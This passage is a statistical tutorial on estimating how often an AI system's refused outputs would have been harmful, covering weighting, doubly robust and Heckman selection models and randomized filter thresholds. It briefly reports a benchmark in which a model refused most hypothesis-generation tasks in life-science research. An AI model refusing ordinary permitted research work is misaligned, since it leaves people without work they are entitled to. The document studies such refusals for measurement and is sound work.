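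*Inverse-probability weighting* gives the same figure by multiplying each visible output by the inverse of its request's chance of being answered. An ordinary request had a 76,000 / 88,000 chance, so each ordinary answer counts 1.158 times. Each risky answer counts three times. The 380 harmful ordinary answers become 440, and the 1,700 risky ones become 5,100.

The adjusted estimate implies that 3,460 of the hidden outputs, or 17.3%, would have been harmful. Their odds of harm are 7.8 times those of the visible outputs, above the 6.4 at which the operator's decision changed. The adjustment uses only a tag already in the log. The tag also strengthens the earlier assumption about direction: if hidden outputs are at least as harmful as visible ones *with the same tag*, the lower bound rises from 2.6% to 5.54%. The worst-case bounds don't change, because the tag doesn't show whether any particular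 hidden output was harmful.

A real log has many features, and few requests will match on all of them. The analyst then needs one model that predicts the chance of an answer, π̂(X), from the recorded features X, and another that predicts harm, μ̂(X), fitted to the visible outputs. Weighting uses only the first, and filling in predicted harm for the hidden outputs uses only the second. The *doubly robust* estimator, also called augmented inverse-probability weighting, combines them:

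$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat\mu(X_i)+\frac{S_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\,\{Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i)\}\right]$$

The doubly robust estimator predicts harm for every request, then corrects the predictions using the weighted errors on visible outputs. Suppose the harm model is right about ordinary requests but predicts a 20% harm rate for risky ones, when the visible rate is 42.5%. Its predictions average 2.84% across all requests. It predicts 800 harmful outputs among the 4,000 visible risky ones, but there are 1,700, so the prediction is 900 too low. Each visible risky output has a weight of three, so the correction adds 2,700 harmful outputs, or 2.7% of all requests, and brings the estimate back to 5.54%.

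The protection works in the other direction as well. If the harm model is right but the analyst gives every request an 80% chance of an answer, the errors within each tag sum to zero and the wrong weights have nothing to multiply. When both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 3.97%. The bias for a given kind of request is the product of two errors:

$$\left(1-\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi}\right)(\hat\mu-\mu)$$

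If either factor is zero, so is the bias. This formula comes from *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026), which studies consumer surveys where a language model predicts every invited person's answer but only some people respond. The prediction serves as one more recorded feature. An operator could add a similar feature by having a second model score how risky each prompt is, answered or not.

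Tigre and Souto also use cross-fitting, which means splitting the records into parts and predicting each part with models fitted to the others. This keeps a flexible model from appearing to predict outcomes it has memorised. Their method also needs a record of everyone invited, including those who never replied, which a truncated log doesn't provide.

Doubly robust estimators need at least one of their two models to be correct, and even then their confidence intervals can contain the truth less often than stated. Tigre and Souto ran 2,000 simulations for each of several settings in which the missing answers could be recovered from recorded features. When at least one model was correct, the average error stayed below 0.03 on the outcome's own scale. But when only the outcome model was correct, the 95% confidence intervals contained the truth in 88% to 94% of runs. When both models were wrong,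 the average error was between 0.06 and 0.27, and in most settings the intervals almost never contained the truth.

### Prompts that never get an answer

All three methods need some visible outputs for every kind of request. A model that refuses many requests can come close to breaking this condition. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tasks from life-science research. Claude Fable 5 refused some of them, and its results cover 63.3% of the data-preparation tasks, 56.9% of the analysis tasks and only 9.1% of the hypothesis-generation tasks. Adjusting by task type would rely on very few hypothesis-generation answers.

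Those few answers could also mislead. Fable scored 76.1 on them, above the top-ranked model's 72.8 for hypothesis generation. Huang and colleagues left Fable out of the ranking because its results were incomplete. They also calculated a combined score, with Claude Opus 5 taking over the tasks that Fable refused, which was 65.9 for hypothesis generation. The combined score is a fair measure of a service that passes refused tasks to another model, but it doesn't estimate what Fable would have scored without refusals.

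A model fitted to the log will produce a prediction for any prompt, even a type the system never answered, so it may hide the lack of data. A more honest approach is to adjust where the log contains answers and use bounds where it doesn't. Suppose 3,000 of the example's risky requests belong to a type that the system always refuses. The other 9,000 risky requests have a harm rate of 42.5%, which gives 3,825 harmful outputs, and the ordinary requests add 440. The 3,000 unanswered requests could add between 0 and 3,000 more. The no-refusal rate is then between about 4.3% and 7.3%, even if the adjustment is perfect everywhere else.

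### Answers that count for too much

The estimate becomes less precise when some kinds of requests almost never get an answer. Suppose the system had answered just 40 of the 12,000 risky requests, 17 of them harmfully. The harm rate among those answers is still 42.5% and the overall estimate is still 5.54%, but each answer represents 300 risky requests. The 95% interval therefore widens from 5.35%–5.73% with 4,000 risky answers to about 3.7%–7.4% with 40.

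The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size. This measure is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 40 risky answers, the 76,040 visible outputs have an effective size of about 2,700, or 3.6% of the total. For reweighting simulated panels, Tigre and Souto treat anything above 10% as adequate, 1% to 10% as marginal and less than 1% as a reason to stop. They warn that the measure becomes unreliable, and can even rise, when two groups barely overlap. In a refusal log, this can happen because a type of prompt with no answers contributes no weights.

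Analysts often cap the weights to keep the estimate stable, but a cap adds bias that can outweigh the reduction in variance. With a cap of 50 in the 40-answer case, the 17 harmful risky answers would count as 850 instead of 5,100, and the weighted estimate would fall from 5.54% to 1.29%. A doubly robust estimator with a good harm model would avoid most of this error, but only by relying on that model. Instead of capping the weights, Tigre and Souto withhold any estimate for which some fitted chance of a response is below 0.001.

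### Difficulty that the features miss

Even with plenty of answers of every kind, the adjustment is wrong if refusal is related to harm in ways the recorded features don't capture. Mavridis and White (2019), in *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis*, point out that this can't be tested from the data, so checking it requires outcomes from another source. Kline and Santos had tax records for people in a 1973 American survey, including people who had given the survey no valid earnings. Within groups of similar people, very high and very low earners were the most likely to have missing answers. Earnings were therefore not missing at random even after accounting for age, schooling and the like, and a topic tag probably describes a prompt more crudely than those features describe a worker.

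Tigre and Souto measured the damage in a semi-synthetic experiment. They took two datasets in which everyone had answered, hid some of the answers by rules they chose, and compared the doubly robust estimate with the known average. One dataset had 2,286 Americans rating the political parties from 0 to 100. The other had 2,058 people deciding, among other tasks, whether to buy grocery products at given prices. They ran each combination of outcome and hiding rule 1,000 times:

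| Outcome | Average error, hiding depends on recorded features | Average error, hiding depends on the answer itself | 95% intervals containing the truth in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of Democratic Party | At most 0.02 points | 5.3 points | 0% |
| Rating of Republican Party | At most 0.03 points | 5.7 points | 0.4% |
| Share who would buy | At most 0.04 percentage points | 1.8 percentage points | 4.2% |

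When the hiding rule used recorded features, the intervals contained the truth about as often as they should. When hiding depended on the answers themselves, the size of the errors depended on how strongly the researchers tied the two together, so it can't be used to predict the size of errors from refusals. Those errors would also come without any warning. For the Democratic Party ratings, all 1,000 estimates passed the check for extreme probabilities, but none of their intervals contained the truth. Across the whole experiment, that check withheld only 99 of 12,000 estimates. It detects prompts with too few answers, which is a separate problem. In the related simulations, where people's chance of responding depended on the missing answer, the error was about 0.23 whether the two models were right or wrong.

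The natural remedy is to use richer features, which the text of the refused prompts can supply. *RAW* takes this approach with public chat logs. It represents each opening prompt by a moderation score for riskiness and an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that places prompts of similar meaning close together. It then applies a cross-fitted doubly robust estimator. Its outcome is whether the user continues the conversation, but the features and estimator would be the same for harm.

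The choice of features strongly affected the estimates. Users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after the model Koala-13b refused than after it answered, but adjusting for the prompt reduced the gap to three points. The moderation score was a weak substitute for the prompt's text. Matching on the score alone paired a refused request to "write a python code to destroy world" with an exam question about the facial nerve. Across the 13 combinations of model and conversation set measured precisely enough to report, score matching typically differed from the main estimate by 4.4 points. Matching on the embedding as well reduced this difference to 1.2 points.

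*RAW* relies on a model being able to refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. One request for a cartoon episode appeared word for word in ten conversations, and the model refused nine times and answered once. Among identical prompts like these, whether the model refuses is close to random. This argument works for harm if the hidden output means the answer the model would give on another try, since the visible answers to the same prompt are such answers. It doesn't work if a filter reads drafts before deciding whether to release them.

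Refusals by the strictest models also depend little on chance. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the fitted chance of refusal was above 90%. *RAW* left it out of the main results because the estimate was too imprecise. Operators would probably most want to know what such a model's refusals conceal, but its log provides the least information about this. Estimates are also less precise when the same people send many similar prompts. In one case, accounting for this made the standard error 6.55 times as large.

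To test for unrecorded causes, *RAW* uses Paul Rosenbaum's method, which calculates how much a hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of refusal, between two prompts that look alike, to overturn the result. This multiplier was more than three in six of the 13 cases, and the paper treats anything below 1.5 as merely suggestive. Many hidden factors wouldn't triple the odds of refusal, but a detail that suggests a real target easily could, and it would also make the answer more harmful. The paper's four estimators mostly agree, but that doesn't help here because they all assume that no such detail is missing from the features.

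Some analysts use AI-generated features without assuming that outcomes are missing at random given those features. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses a language model to extract information from chat transcripts when customers leave no rating, then uses that information to narrow the bounds on the average rating. The extracted measure serves as a shadow variable, meaning that it is related to the outcome but, once the outcome is known, does not help predict whether the outcome is missing. A risk score for prompts is unlikely to meet this condition. The same alarming words affect both the score and the chance of refusal, so the score would probably predict refusal even among equally harmful outputs.

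The odds-ratio method also works after adjustment, and a harm estimate based on recorded features should come with it. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) shows how to build a parameter of this kind into a doubly robust estimator. With two tags the arithmetic is simple enough to do directly. The odds ratio now compares hidden and visible outputs with the same tag:

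| Odds of harm, hidden relative to visible with the same tag | Hidden rate, ordinary | Hidden rate, risky | No-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 27.0% | 4.27% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 42.5% | 5.54% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 59.6% | 6.97% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 78.7% | 8.67% |

Before adjustment, the harm rate was within the operator's 5% limit unless the hidden outputs had more than 6.4 times the odds of harm of the visible ones. After adjustment, the rate is above 5% unless the hidden outputs have less than about 0.76 times the odds of visible outputs with the same tag. To justify removing the filter, the operator would have to argue that it refuses the *safer* requests within each tag. A clumsy filter could do this, and the operator could check directly by recovering even a small sample of the 8,000 hidden risky outputs.

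## Fitting the Heckman model to yes-or-no harm

To use the odds-ratio table, the operator has to assume how much more harmful hidden outputs are than visible ones with the same tag. With a selection model, the operator can try to estimate this difference from the log. The model has one equation for whether an output is visible, another for whether it is harmful, and a correlation, ρ, that links the two.

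### The two equations

The method is easiest to follow with a continuous outcome, so suppose that graders score each visible answer for severity from 0 to 100 instead of labelling it harmful or harmless. For request *i*, the outcome equation is

$$y_i = x_i\beta + u_{1i}$$

and the selection equation is

$$S_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ z_i\gamma + u_{2i} > 0, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here *x* holds the recorded features that predict severity, *z* holds those that predict whether the output is visible, and β and γ are the weights to estimate. The errors *u*₁ and *u*₂ represent everything else that affects severity and visibility, respectively.

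Heckman's model assumes that the two errors are jointly normal and independent of the features. The first has standard deviation σ, the second has standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. (The 1 is only a convention. The log shows whether the selection total is above zero, so doubling every term in it would change nothing.)

As noted earlier, the "security" tag misses phrasing that suggests a real target. Such phrasing makes an answer less likely, which lowers *u*₂, and makes any answer more harmful, which raises *u*₁. Many prompts like this make ρ negative. If ρ is zero, outputs are missing at random and the earlier adjustments are enough.

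### Two steps for a severity score

The analyst wants β, but can only run the regression on visible outputs. Among those, the average severity for given features is

$$E[y_i \mid S_i=1] = x_i\beta + E[u_{1i} \mid u_{2i} > -z_i\gamma]$$

An ordinary regression leaves out the last term. Joint normality supplies it. If two errors are jointly normal, *u*₁ equals ρσ*u*₂ plus noise that has nothing to do with *u*₂. The missing term is therefore ρσ times the average of *u*₂ among requests that got an answer. For a standard normal variable cut off below −*z*γ, that average is

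$$\lambda(z_i\gamma) = \frac{\phi(z_i\gamma)}{\Phi(z_i\gamma)}$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. This is the *inverse Mills ratio*. It is close to zero for a request that was almost certain to get an answer and grows as the chance of an answer falls. Substituting it gives the corrected regression:

$$E[y_i \mid S_i=1] = x_i\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(z_i\gamma)$$

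In the first step, the analyst fits a probit to all requests to predict whether each output is visible. A probit is a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that uses Φ to convert a weighted sum of features into a probability. The analyst uses the fitted probit to calculate λ for each request. In the second step, the analyst regresses severity on *x* and λ using only the visible outputs. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

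The added term measures how unusual a request's unrecorded traits must have been for it to get an answer. A recipe request gets answered without any unusual traits. If a risky prompt of a kind that is usually refused got an answer, it must have had some favourable trait that the features missed. If that trait also makes answers milder, the visible answers to risky prompts are milder than the hidden ones would have been.

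In the tagged version of the example log, ordinary requests had an 86.4% chance of an answer, which gives λ = 0.25, and risky ones had a 33.3% chance, which gives λ = 1.09. If σ is 10 points and ρ is −0.5, the coefficient on λ is −5. Visible ordinary answers are then 1.3 points milder on average than all ordinary answers, and visible risky answers are 5.5 points milder than all risky answers. If the visible risky answers average 30, the average over all risky requests would be about 35.5 and the average for the hidden ones about 38.

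Ordinary regression software prints the wrong standard errors for the second step because it treats λ as known, when the first step only estimated it. Selection also shrinks the spread of the errors by different amounts for different requests, while the ordinary formula assumes a constant spread. The documentation for the *heckman* command in the statistics package Stata gives Heckman's own variance formula as the default and resampling methods as alternatives. Both steps have to be repeated on each resample. Because one refusal can block the rest of a conversation, an analyst should resample whole conversations instead of single requests.

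The same command can also estimate both equations at once by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. This is more precise than the two-step method if the errors are normally distributed, but it depends more on that assumption.

By default, Stata treats any record with a blank outcome as hidden. If a grader skipped 800 visible answers, the command would count them as refusals. The analyst can prevent this by supplying a separate visibility variable and dealing with the skipped answers first.

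### Why a yes-or-no label needs a different model

The usual approach for a harm label is to assume an unseen severity, *x*β + *u*₁, and call the output harmful if the severity is above zero. The log records only whether it is above zero, so σ is now fixed at 1 as well. Keeping the two steps but replacing the second regression with a probit that includes λ gives only an approximation, Φ(*x*β + ρλ), to the probability of harm among visible outputs.

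In a linear regression, only the average of the error matters, and λ corrects the average. A probit depends on the whole distribution of the error. Among visible outputs, that distribution has a smaller spread than before and is no longer normal. The exact probability is

$$P(Y_i=1 \mid S_i=1) = \frac{\Phi_2(x_i\beta,\, z_i\gamma;\, \rho)}{\Phi(z_i\gamma)}$$

where Φ₂(*a*, *b*; ρ) is the chance that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below *a* and *b*.

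In the example log, if the analyst knew that ρ was −0.5, the exact formula would turn the visible rate of 2.6% into a no-refusal rate of 5.0%. The shortcut would give 3.9%, missing almost half of the correction, and an operator with a 5% limit who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the rate was comfortably below the limit. Allowing for the smaller spread raises the shortcut's estimate to 4.8%, and the remaining gap comes from the change in shape.

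The model designed for this case is the *probit with sample selection*, which Stata's *heckprobit* fits by maximum likelihood. Each request contributes one of three probabilities:

| Request | Probability under the model |
|---|---|
| Hidden | 1 − Φ(*z*γ) |
| Visible and harmful | Φ₂(*x*β, *z*γ; ρ) |
| Visible and harmless | Φ₂(−*x*β, *z*γ; −ρ) |

For any one request these add up to 1. The log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms over the whole log:

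$$\ell = \sum_{\text{hidden}}\ln[1-\Phi(z_i\gamma)] + \sum_{\text{harmful}}\ln\Phi_2(x_i\beta, z_i\gamma; \rho) + \sum_{\text{harmless}}\ln\Phi_2(-x_i\beta, z_i\gamma; -\rho)$$

The software searches for the β, γ and ρ that make this sum as large as possible. Hidden outputs contribute to the sum only through the selection equation.

The no-refusal rate is the average predicted probability of harm over *all* N requests, hidden ones included:

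$$\hat P(Y=1) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x_i\hat\beta)$$

The predicted probability of harm doesn't use λ or the selection equation, because it describes what would happen if the system answered everything. Stata's *heckprobit postestimation* makes this probability the default prediction. The analyst still has to average it over all requests, including those without visible outputs. In the tagged log with ρ = 0, the model predicts 0.5% for ordinary requests and 42.5% for risky ones. Averaging over all 100,000 requests gives 5.54%, as before. Averaging over only the 80,000 with visible outputs gives 2.6%, which undoes the correction.

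### What the example log can't settle

Now ignore the tags, so that each equation contains only a constant. The selection constant has to reproduce the 80% of requests that got an answer, which makes it 0.84. The outcome constant and ρ together have to reproduce the 2.08% of requests with a visible, harmful output. For any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, some constant does this exactly:

| Error correlation (ρ) | Harm rate among hidden outputs | No-refusal rate | Log-likelihood |
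|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 2.1% | −59,684 |
| 0 | 2.6% | 2.6% | −59,684 |
| −0.5 | 14.6% | 5.0% | −59,684 |
| −0.8 | 39.9% | 10.1% | −59,684 |

Every row predicts 20,000 hidden outputs, 2,080 visible harmful outputs and 77,920 visible harmless outputs. The log-likelihoods are identical because the model has three unknowns and the log gives only two independent proportions.

As ρ falls from 1 towards −1, the no-refusal rate rises from Manski's lower bound, 2.08%, towards his upper bound, 22.08%. Without covariates, the Heckman model therefore only matches each rate between the bounds to a value of ρ. The rate reaches the operator's 5% limit at a ρ of about −0.5, so the decision to remove the filter depends on ρ, which the operator can't estimate from these counts.

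Adding the ordinary and risky tags to both equations still doesn't determine ρ, because the log then gives four proportions, two for each tag, and the model has five unknowns. But the tags do change what ρ means. It no longer includes the correlation that arises because risky prompts get both more refusals and more harmful answers, only the correlation from causes that the tags miss. Setting ρ to −0.5 within each tag gives a no-refusal harm rate of about 8.7%, against 5.0% for the same value without tags. An analyst therefore can't take a plausible ρ from a model with different features.

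Using a single ρ also fixes how the difference between hidden and visible outputs varies between tags. At −0.5, hidden risky outputs would be harmful 75% of the time, with odds of harm about four times those of visible risky outputs. Hidden ordinary outputs would be harmful 4.7% of the time, with odds about ten times those of visible ordinary outputs. The normal distribution imposes this pattern, which someone who thinks in odds ratios would probably not have chosen.

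With a long list of features or a continuous one, such as a moderation score, the software will usually report a single estimate of ρ. Without an instrument, that estimate comes from the assumed shape of the errors and of the features' effects, so it doesn't show that the data have settled the value of ρ. Stata's documentation warns that it would be hard for anyone to take such results seriously, because theory gives no firm basis for those shapes.

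### A test against known answers

Reniers, Araya and colleagues (2009), in *Implications of the HIV testing protocol for refusal bias in seroprevalence surveys*, checked a selection model against outcomes they already knew. Nurses at a hospital in Addis Ababa offered patients aged 16 and over three options: take an HIV test and receive the result with counselling (group A, 1,168 people), take the test without receiving the result (group B, 164), or refuse the test (group C, 215).

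Group B makes the test possible. These patients declined part of what the nurses offered, but the researchers still had their results. Reniers and colleagues hid those results from the model, estimated the HIV rate for groups A and B together, and compared the estimate with the rate they had measured. They then applied the model to all three groups, where no one knew the true rate:

| Groups in the estimate | Treated as hidden | Ordinary probit (95% interval) | Probit with selection (95% interval) | Measured rate (95% interval) |
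|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | 17.7% (16.4–19.1) | 23.1% (21.7–24.4) | 22.2% (19.9–24.4) |
| A, B and C | B and C | 17.8% (16.6–19.1) | 23.4% (22.1–24.7) | Unknown |
| A, B and C | C | 21.4% (20.2–22.7) | 23.7% (22.4–25.0) | Unknown |

In the test, the selection model's estimate was off by 0.9 points and the ordinary probit's by 4.5. The estimates for all patients are also encouraging, because the selection model's is nearly the same whether or not group B's results are available, while the ordinary probit's changes by 3.6 points.

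The result depended heavily on the selection equation, though. With only sex, age, marital status and education in it, the model estimated ρ at zero and the HIV rate came out too low. When the researchers added which counsellor had approached the patient, the rate came out significantly too high. It came close only once they included information about the patient's health. They could tell which version was best because they knew the true rate, but someone working from a refusal log wouldn't know it and so couldn't choose between the three this way.

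The health information was also better than a real analyst would have. For each diagnosis on admission, such as pneumonia, Reniers and colleagues used the share of tested patients who had HIV as a feature. The tested patients included group B, so results that were supposed to be hidden went into one of the model's main predictors. The equivalent in an AI log would be a topic risk score based partly on the refused outputs. Both models used this feature, so it doesn't explain why the selection model did better, but it probably made the test easier than a real application.

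Whether patients took the test depended heavily on their counsellor. Some counsellors had total refusal rates below 10%, while others had rates between 20% and 43%. The researchers used the counsellor's identity to predict consent but left it out of the equation for HIV status, so the model had a candidate instrument, which most refusal logs lack.

The selection model's interval is narrower than the measured rate's, even though the model relies on predicted results for group B and the measured rate does not. The reported intervals probably reflect how much predictions vary between patients and leave out most of the uncertainty about ρ.

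Another problem with the benchmark is that the paper gives two incompatible HIV rates for the tested patients. The table of diagnoses gives 22.2% of 1,331 people, which matches the 295 positive results in its rows. The table of consent groups gives 27.5% for group A and 49.6% for group B, or about 30% combined, and the text gives 29.7%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The consent table's percentages seem to describe a different set of patients. 49.6% can't be a share of 164 people, because 81 people would be 49.4% and 82 would be 50.0%. An ordinary probit's predictions also average close to the rate in the data it was fitted to, so if group A's rate had been 27.5%, the probit would have estimated something near that instead of 17.7%. Therefore, 22.2% looks like the right benchmark for these models. If the true rate were 29.7%, the selection model would have closed less than half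 of the gap.

Even taken at face value, this is one success in one hospital, with 12% of the outcomes hidden. Group B agreed to a blood test and declined only to hear the result, a milder decision than refusing the test outright. This result shows that the method can recover a hidden rate when the analyst has strong predictors of both consent and infection, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a log with only a topic tag and a moderation score.

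### How the method goes wrong in practice

Criminologists have used the Heckman correction for decades, mostly to study the length of prison sentences, which is known only for people sent to prison. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used some form of it. Most of the mistakes they found would be as easy to make with a refusal log.

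Fewer than a quarter of the articles clearly used a probit in the first step. Most used a logit, a similar regression that assumes a different error distribution. The difference matters mainly when the chance of selection is close to 0 or 1, as it is for many requests in refusal logs. Only three articles gave clear evidence of calculating the inverse Mills ratio, λ. Many others used the predicted probability of selection instead, which isn't interchangeable with λ. As the probability of an answer rises from 33% to 86%, λ falls from 1.09 to 0.25, and the relationship between them is curved. When both equations contain the same features, the two-step method can produce an answer only because of that curve.

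About a third of the articles had a yes-or-no outcome in the second step, such as whether a court convicted someone. Bushway and colleagues, citing Dubin and Rivers, say the two-step method has no simple counterpart for such outcomes. They also found no article in the journal that mentioned correcting the standard errors. In their own sentencing data, the uncorrected standard errors were about 10% too small in one version of the model and up to 30% too small in others. Standard software now prevents most of these mistakes if the analyst uses the command built for the type of outcome instead of assembling the steps by hand.

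Software can't supply an instrument, and 21 of the 25 articles reported none. Many authors found that the correction barely changed their results and concluded that selection wasn't a problem. Bushway and colleagues point out that the correction may just as well have failed to detect it. In the Addis Ababa study, for example, the model with only demographic features estimated ρ at zero, even though the researchers knew that the hidden patients had changed the overall rate. A ρ near zero in a refusal log is therefore weak evidence that refusals don't bias the estimated harm rate.

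Bushway and colleagues also tried the method on 148,890 Pennsylvania criminal cases, 79,444 of which ended in incarceration. Without a correction, men received sentences 0.37 months longer than women in comparable cases. With the two-step correction and no instrument, the difference was 2.33 months. The standard error of the corrected estimate was only 0.126 months, so the estimate did not look doubtful on its own.

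They decided not to trust it because of two other signs. The first was the condition number, which measures how far small changes in the data can move the estimates. It was 19.66, just under the rough limit of 20, because λ was nearly a combination of the other features. Second, the maximum-likelihood version failed to converge, meaning that its search did not settle on a best set of values. It converged only when they replaced sentence length with its logarithm, which is closer to normally distributed. The two-step method produced an answer with both measures of length.

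Failure to converge is therefore useful information, and an analyst shouldn't keep changing the settings until the model converges. Even the correct model for yes-or-no outcomes can fail to converge. Bushway and colleagues describe a study of police traffic stops that used a suitable two-equation probit, which didn't converge because the study had no instrument. In the hospital study, Reniers and colleagues got similar HIV rates when they replaced their infection score with a separate indicator for each diagnosis, but one of those selection models didn't converge.

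An estimate of ρ close to −1 or 1 is another warning. In the example log, a ρ near −1 puts the no-refusal rate close to the implausible upper bound of 22.08%. The two-step method can even produce a value outside the possible range, since it divides one estimate by another. Stata then moves ρ to the nearest limit by default, so a printed value of exactly −1 may conceal an impossible one. Its maximum-likelihood routine searches over a transformed version of ρ that has no limits:

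$$\operatorname{atanh}\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

On this scale, −3.8 corresponds to a ρ of −0.999. If the search ends at a value like that with a very large standard error, it has probably moved towards the limit of ρ = −1 without finding a best value.

The analyst should also refit the model after adding or removing one feature at a time. Some change in the results is normal, because ρ reflects whatever the features leave out. But if removing the prompt's language moves the no-refusal rate from 4% to 9%, the estimate depends on a choice that the analyst can't justify from the log. The hospital model's change from too low to too high shows that this can happen even with a plausible instrument.

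It also helps to fix ρ at a series of values, such as −0.9, −0.8 and so on up to 0.9, and refit the other parameters each time. A plot of the log-likelihood against ρ then shows how tightly the data constrain ρ. A clear single peak means the data and the model's assumptions together favour one value. Two peaks mean the software may have stopped at the lower one. In the example log the plot is flat at −59,684, so the result to report is the whole column of harm rates.

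## Finding a variable that shifts refusal but not harm

An instrument is a variable that affects refusal but has no other link to harm. The operator needs one to have evidence for choosing among the values of ρ that fit the example log equally well. For example, if a stricter filter hides more requests and the number of harmful answers drops, the size of the drop shows how harmful the newly hidden requests were.

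### What the model relies on without an instrument

When both equations contain the same features, the two-step method depends on the inverse Mills ratio, λ, being nonlinear. But *Bayesian variable selection in sample selection models using spike-and-slab priors* (Iqbal, Ogundimu and Rubio, 2023) describes λ as nearly linear over wide ranges.

If five equally common kinds of prompt have selection totals, *z*γ, of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, their chances of an answer run from 16% to 84%. Across them, λ falls from 1.53 to 0.29, and its correlation with the total is −0.995. If the total also predicts severity, this correlation makes the standard error of λ's coefficient almost ten times as large as it would be if λ and the total were unrelated. Bushway and colleagues cite two sentencing studies in which λ had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the seriousness of the crime. The researchers in those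 studies could fit the model only by dropping seriousness from the equation for sentence length, where it plainly belongs.

A large log can make the estimate precise again, especially if it includes many requests that almost always get an answer, because λ flattens out for those requests. But precision doesn't make the estimate credible. If severity rises faster among the riskiest prompts, a model that assumes it rises in a straight line can fit the curve by adjusting ρ, which wrongly attributes the curve to selection.

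*The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) recommends checking for collinearity before choosing an estimator. When collinearity is a problem, Puhani finds that ordinary regression on the visible cases is the most robust of the simple options. That regression still doesn't account for unrecorded causes, so following this advice for a refusal log means returning to the feature adjustment and its table of odds ratios.

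Some newer methods need no instrument. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) relies on a particular kind of nonlinearity in the chance of selection. Its argument fails if that chance depends on a single weighted sum of the features, as it does in a probit.

A variable that predicts refusal can be left out of the harm equation only if it does not also predict harm. A prompt's length, for example, may predict refusal, but it probably predicts harm too. Iqbal and colleagues warn that adding variables only to make the model work risks misspecifying it.

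### A trial with two filter thresholds

An operator's best instrument is a filter threshold that it assigns at random. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) describes a precedent from survey research, in which DiNardo and colleagues created an instrument by randomly varying how intensively they followed up participants in Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment.

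Consider a new log of 200,000 requests, half of them assigned to a lenient threshold and half to a strict one. The true no-refusal rate is 5% and ρ is −0.5, but the operator knows neither. The normal model with these values produces the following shares:

| Share of all requests in the arm | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 10% | 30% |
| Visible and harmful | 3.06% | 1.42% |
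| Visible and harmless | 86.94% | 68.58% |
| Worst-case bounds on the no-refusal rate | 3.06%–13.06% | 1.42%–31.42% |

Random assignment gives both arms the same no-refusal rate, apart from chance, so the rate must fall within both arms' bounds. The combined range is 3.06% to 13.06%, the same as the lenient arm's range. The two are always the same when the strict filter hides everything the lenient one hides.

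The strict arm is useful for a different reason. If it hides everything the lenient filter hides, the arms differ only in the 20% of requests that the strict filter alone hides. Their harm rate is the drop in visible harm divided by the drop in visibility:

$$\frac{0.0306-0.0142}{0.90-0.70}=0.082$$

About 8.2% of these requests would have produced harmful answers, with a 95% interval from roughly 7.5% to 8.9%. The operator got this estimate without reading any of the outputs that the strict filter hid.

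Neither arm shows what happens to the 10% of requests that both filters hide. Picture all the requests in order, from the most readily answered to the most readily refused. The first 70% get an answer in both arms, and 1.42 / 70, or 2.03%, of their answers are harmful. The next 20% have a harm rate of 8.2%. An estimate for the last 10% has to come from an assumption about how that trend continues:

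| Assumption | Harm rate in the last 10% | No-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same harm rate as the 20% before them | 8.2% | 3.88% |
| Harm rises in a straight line along the ordering | 10.3% | 4.09% |
| Heckman's two-step method, treating the harm label as a score | 12.3% | 4.29% |
| Probit with sample selection | 19.4% | 5.00% |

An analyst can also get the first row's estimate by drawing a straight line through the two arms' visible-harm shares and extending it to zero refusals, which gives 3.06% + 0.10 × 8.2% = 3.88%. The probit with selection gives the right answer only because the example has normal errors.

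All four methods fit the trial perfectly and estimate the same harm rate, 8.2%, for requests whose refusal depended on the instrument. *On Heckits, LATE, and Numerical Equivalence* (Kline and Walters, 2017) proves this for a wide class of selection models with a two-valued instrument. The models' assumptions affect only the estimates for other requests.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for these differences between the models' estimates. With 100,000 requests in each arm, the probit's 95% interval would run from about 4.7% to 5.3%, which excludes the estimates from the other three models even though they fit the data equally well. For the operator with a 5% limit, the choice of model matters more than the sampling error.

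If the requests that both filters hide are at least as harmful as those that only the strict filter hides, 3.88% becomes the lower bound and 13.06% is the upper bound. The assumption seems reasonable when the filters are two thresholds on a decent risk score.

A third arm could help choose between the models. If its filter hid only 5% of requests, the probit predicts that about 3.8% of all requests would be visible and harmful, while the flat assumption in the first row predicts about 3.5%, with a sampling error of roughly 0.1 points. An arm between the existing two would distinguish the models much less clearly.

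The arms also need to hide sufficiently different shares of requests. If the filters hid 10% and 11% of requests, the interval around the harm rate for the requests hidden only by the stricter filter would extend about 15 percentage points in each direction. Operators may be unwilling to loosen a filter much on live traffic, so a real trial could easily end up with thresholds this close together.

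### What could go wrong with a random threshold

Random assignment makes the two groups of requests alike at the start, but it doesn't guarantee that the threshold affects only visibility. Some systems pass a blocked request to a second model or rerun the first. The stricter threshold then changes the answer, and counting the replacement as the original answer breaks the exclusion restriction. A refusal early in a conversation can also affect later turns.

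Users may rephrase a request after it is blocked. The strict arm then contains more second attempts, which come disproportionately from people with risky requests. If the operator randomises each request separately, some of these attempts also land in the lenient arm. Signs of this problem are more requests per user in the strict arm and near-duplicate prompts soon after blocks. To avoid it, the operator can assign each user to a single threshold and analyse only that user's first request.

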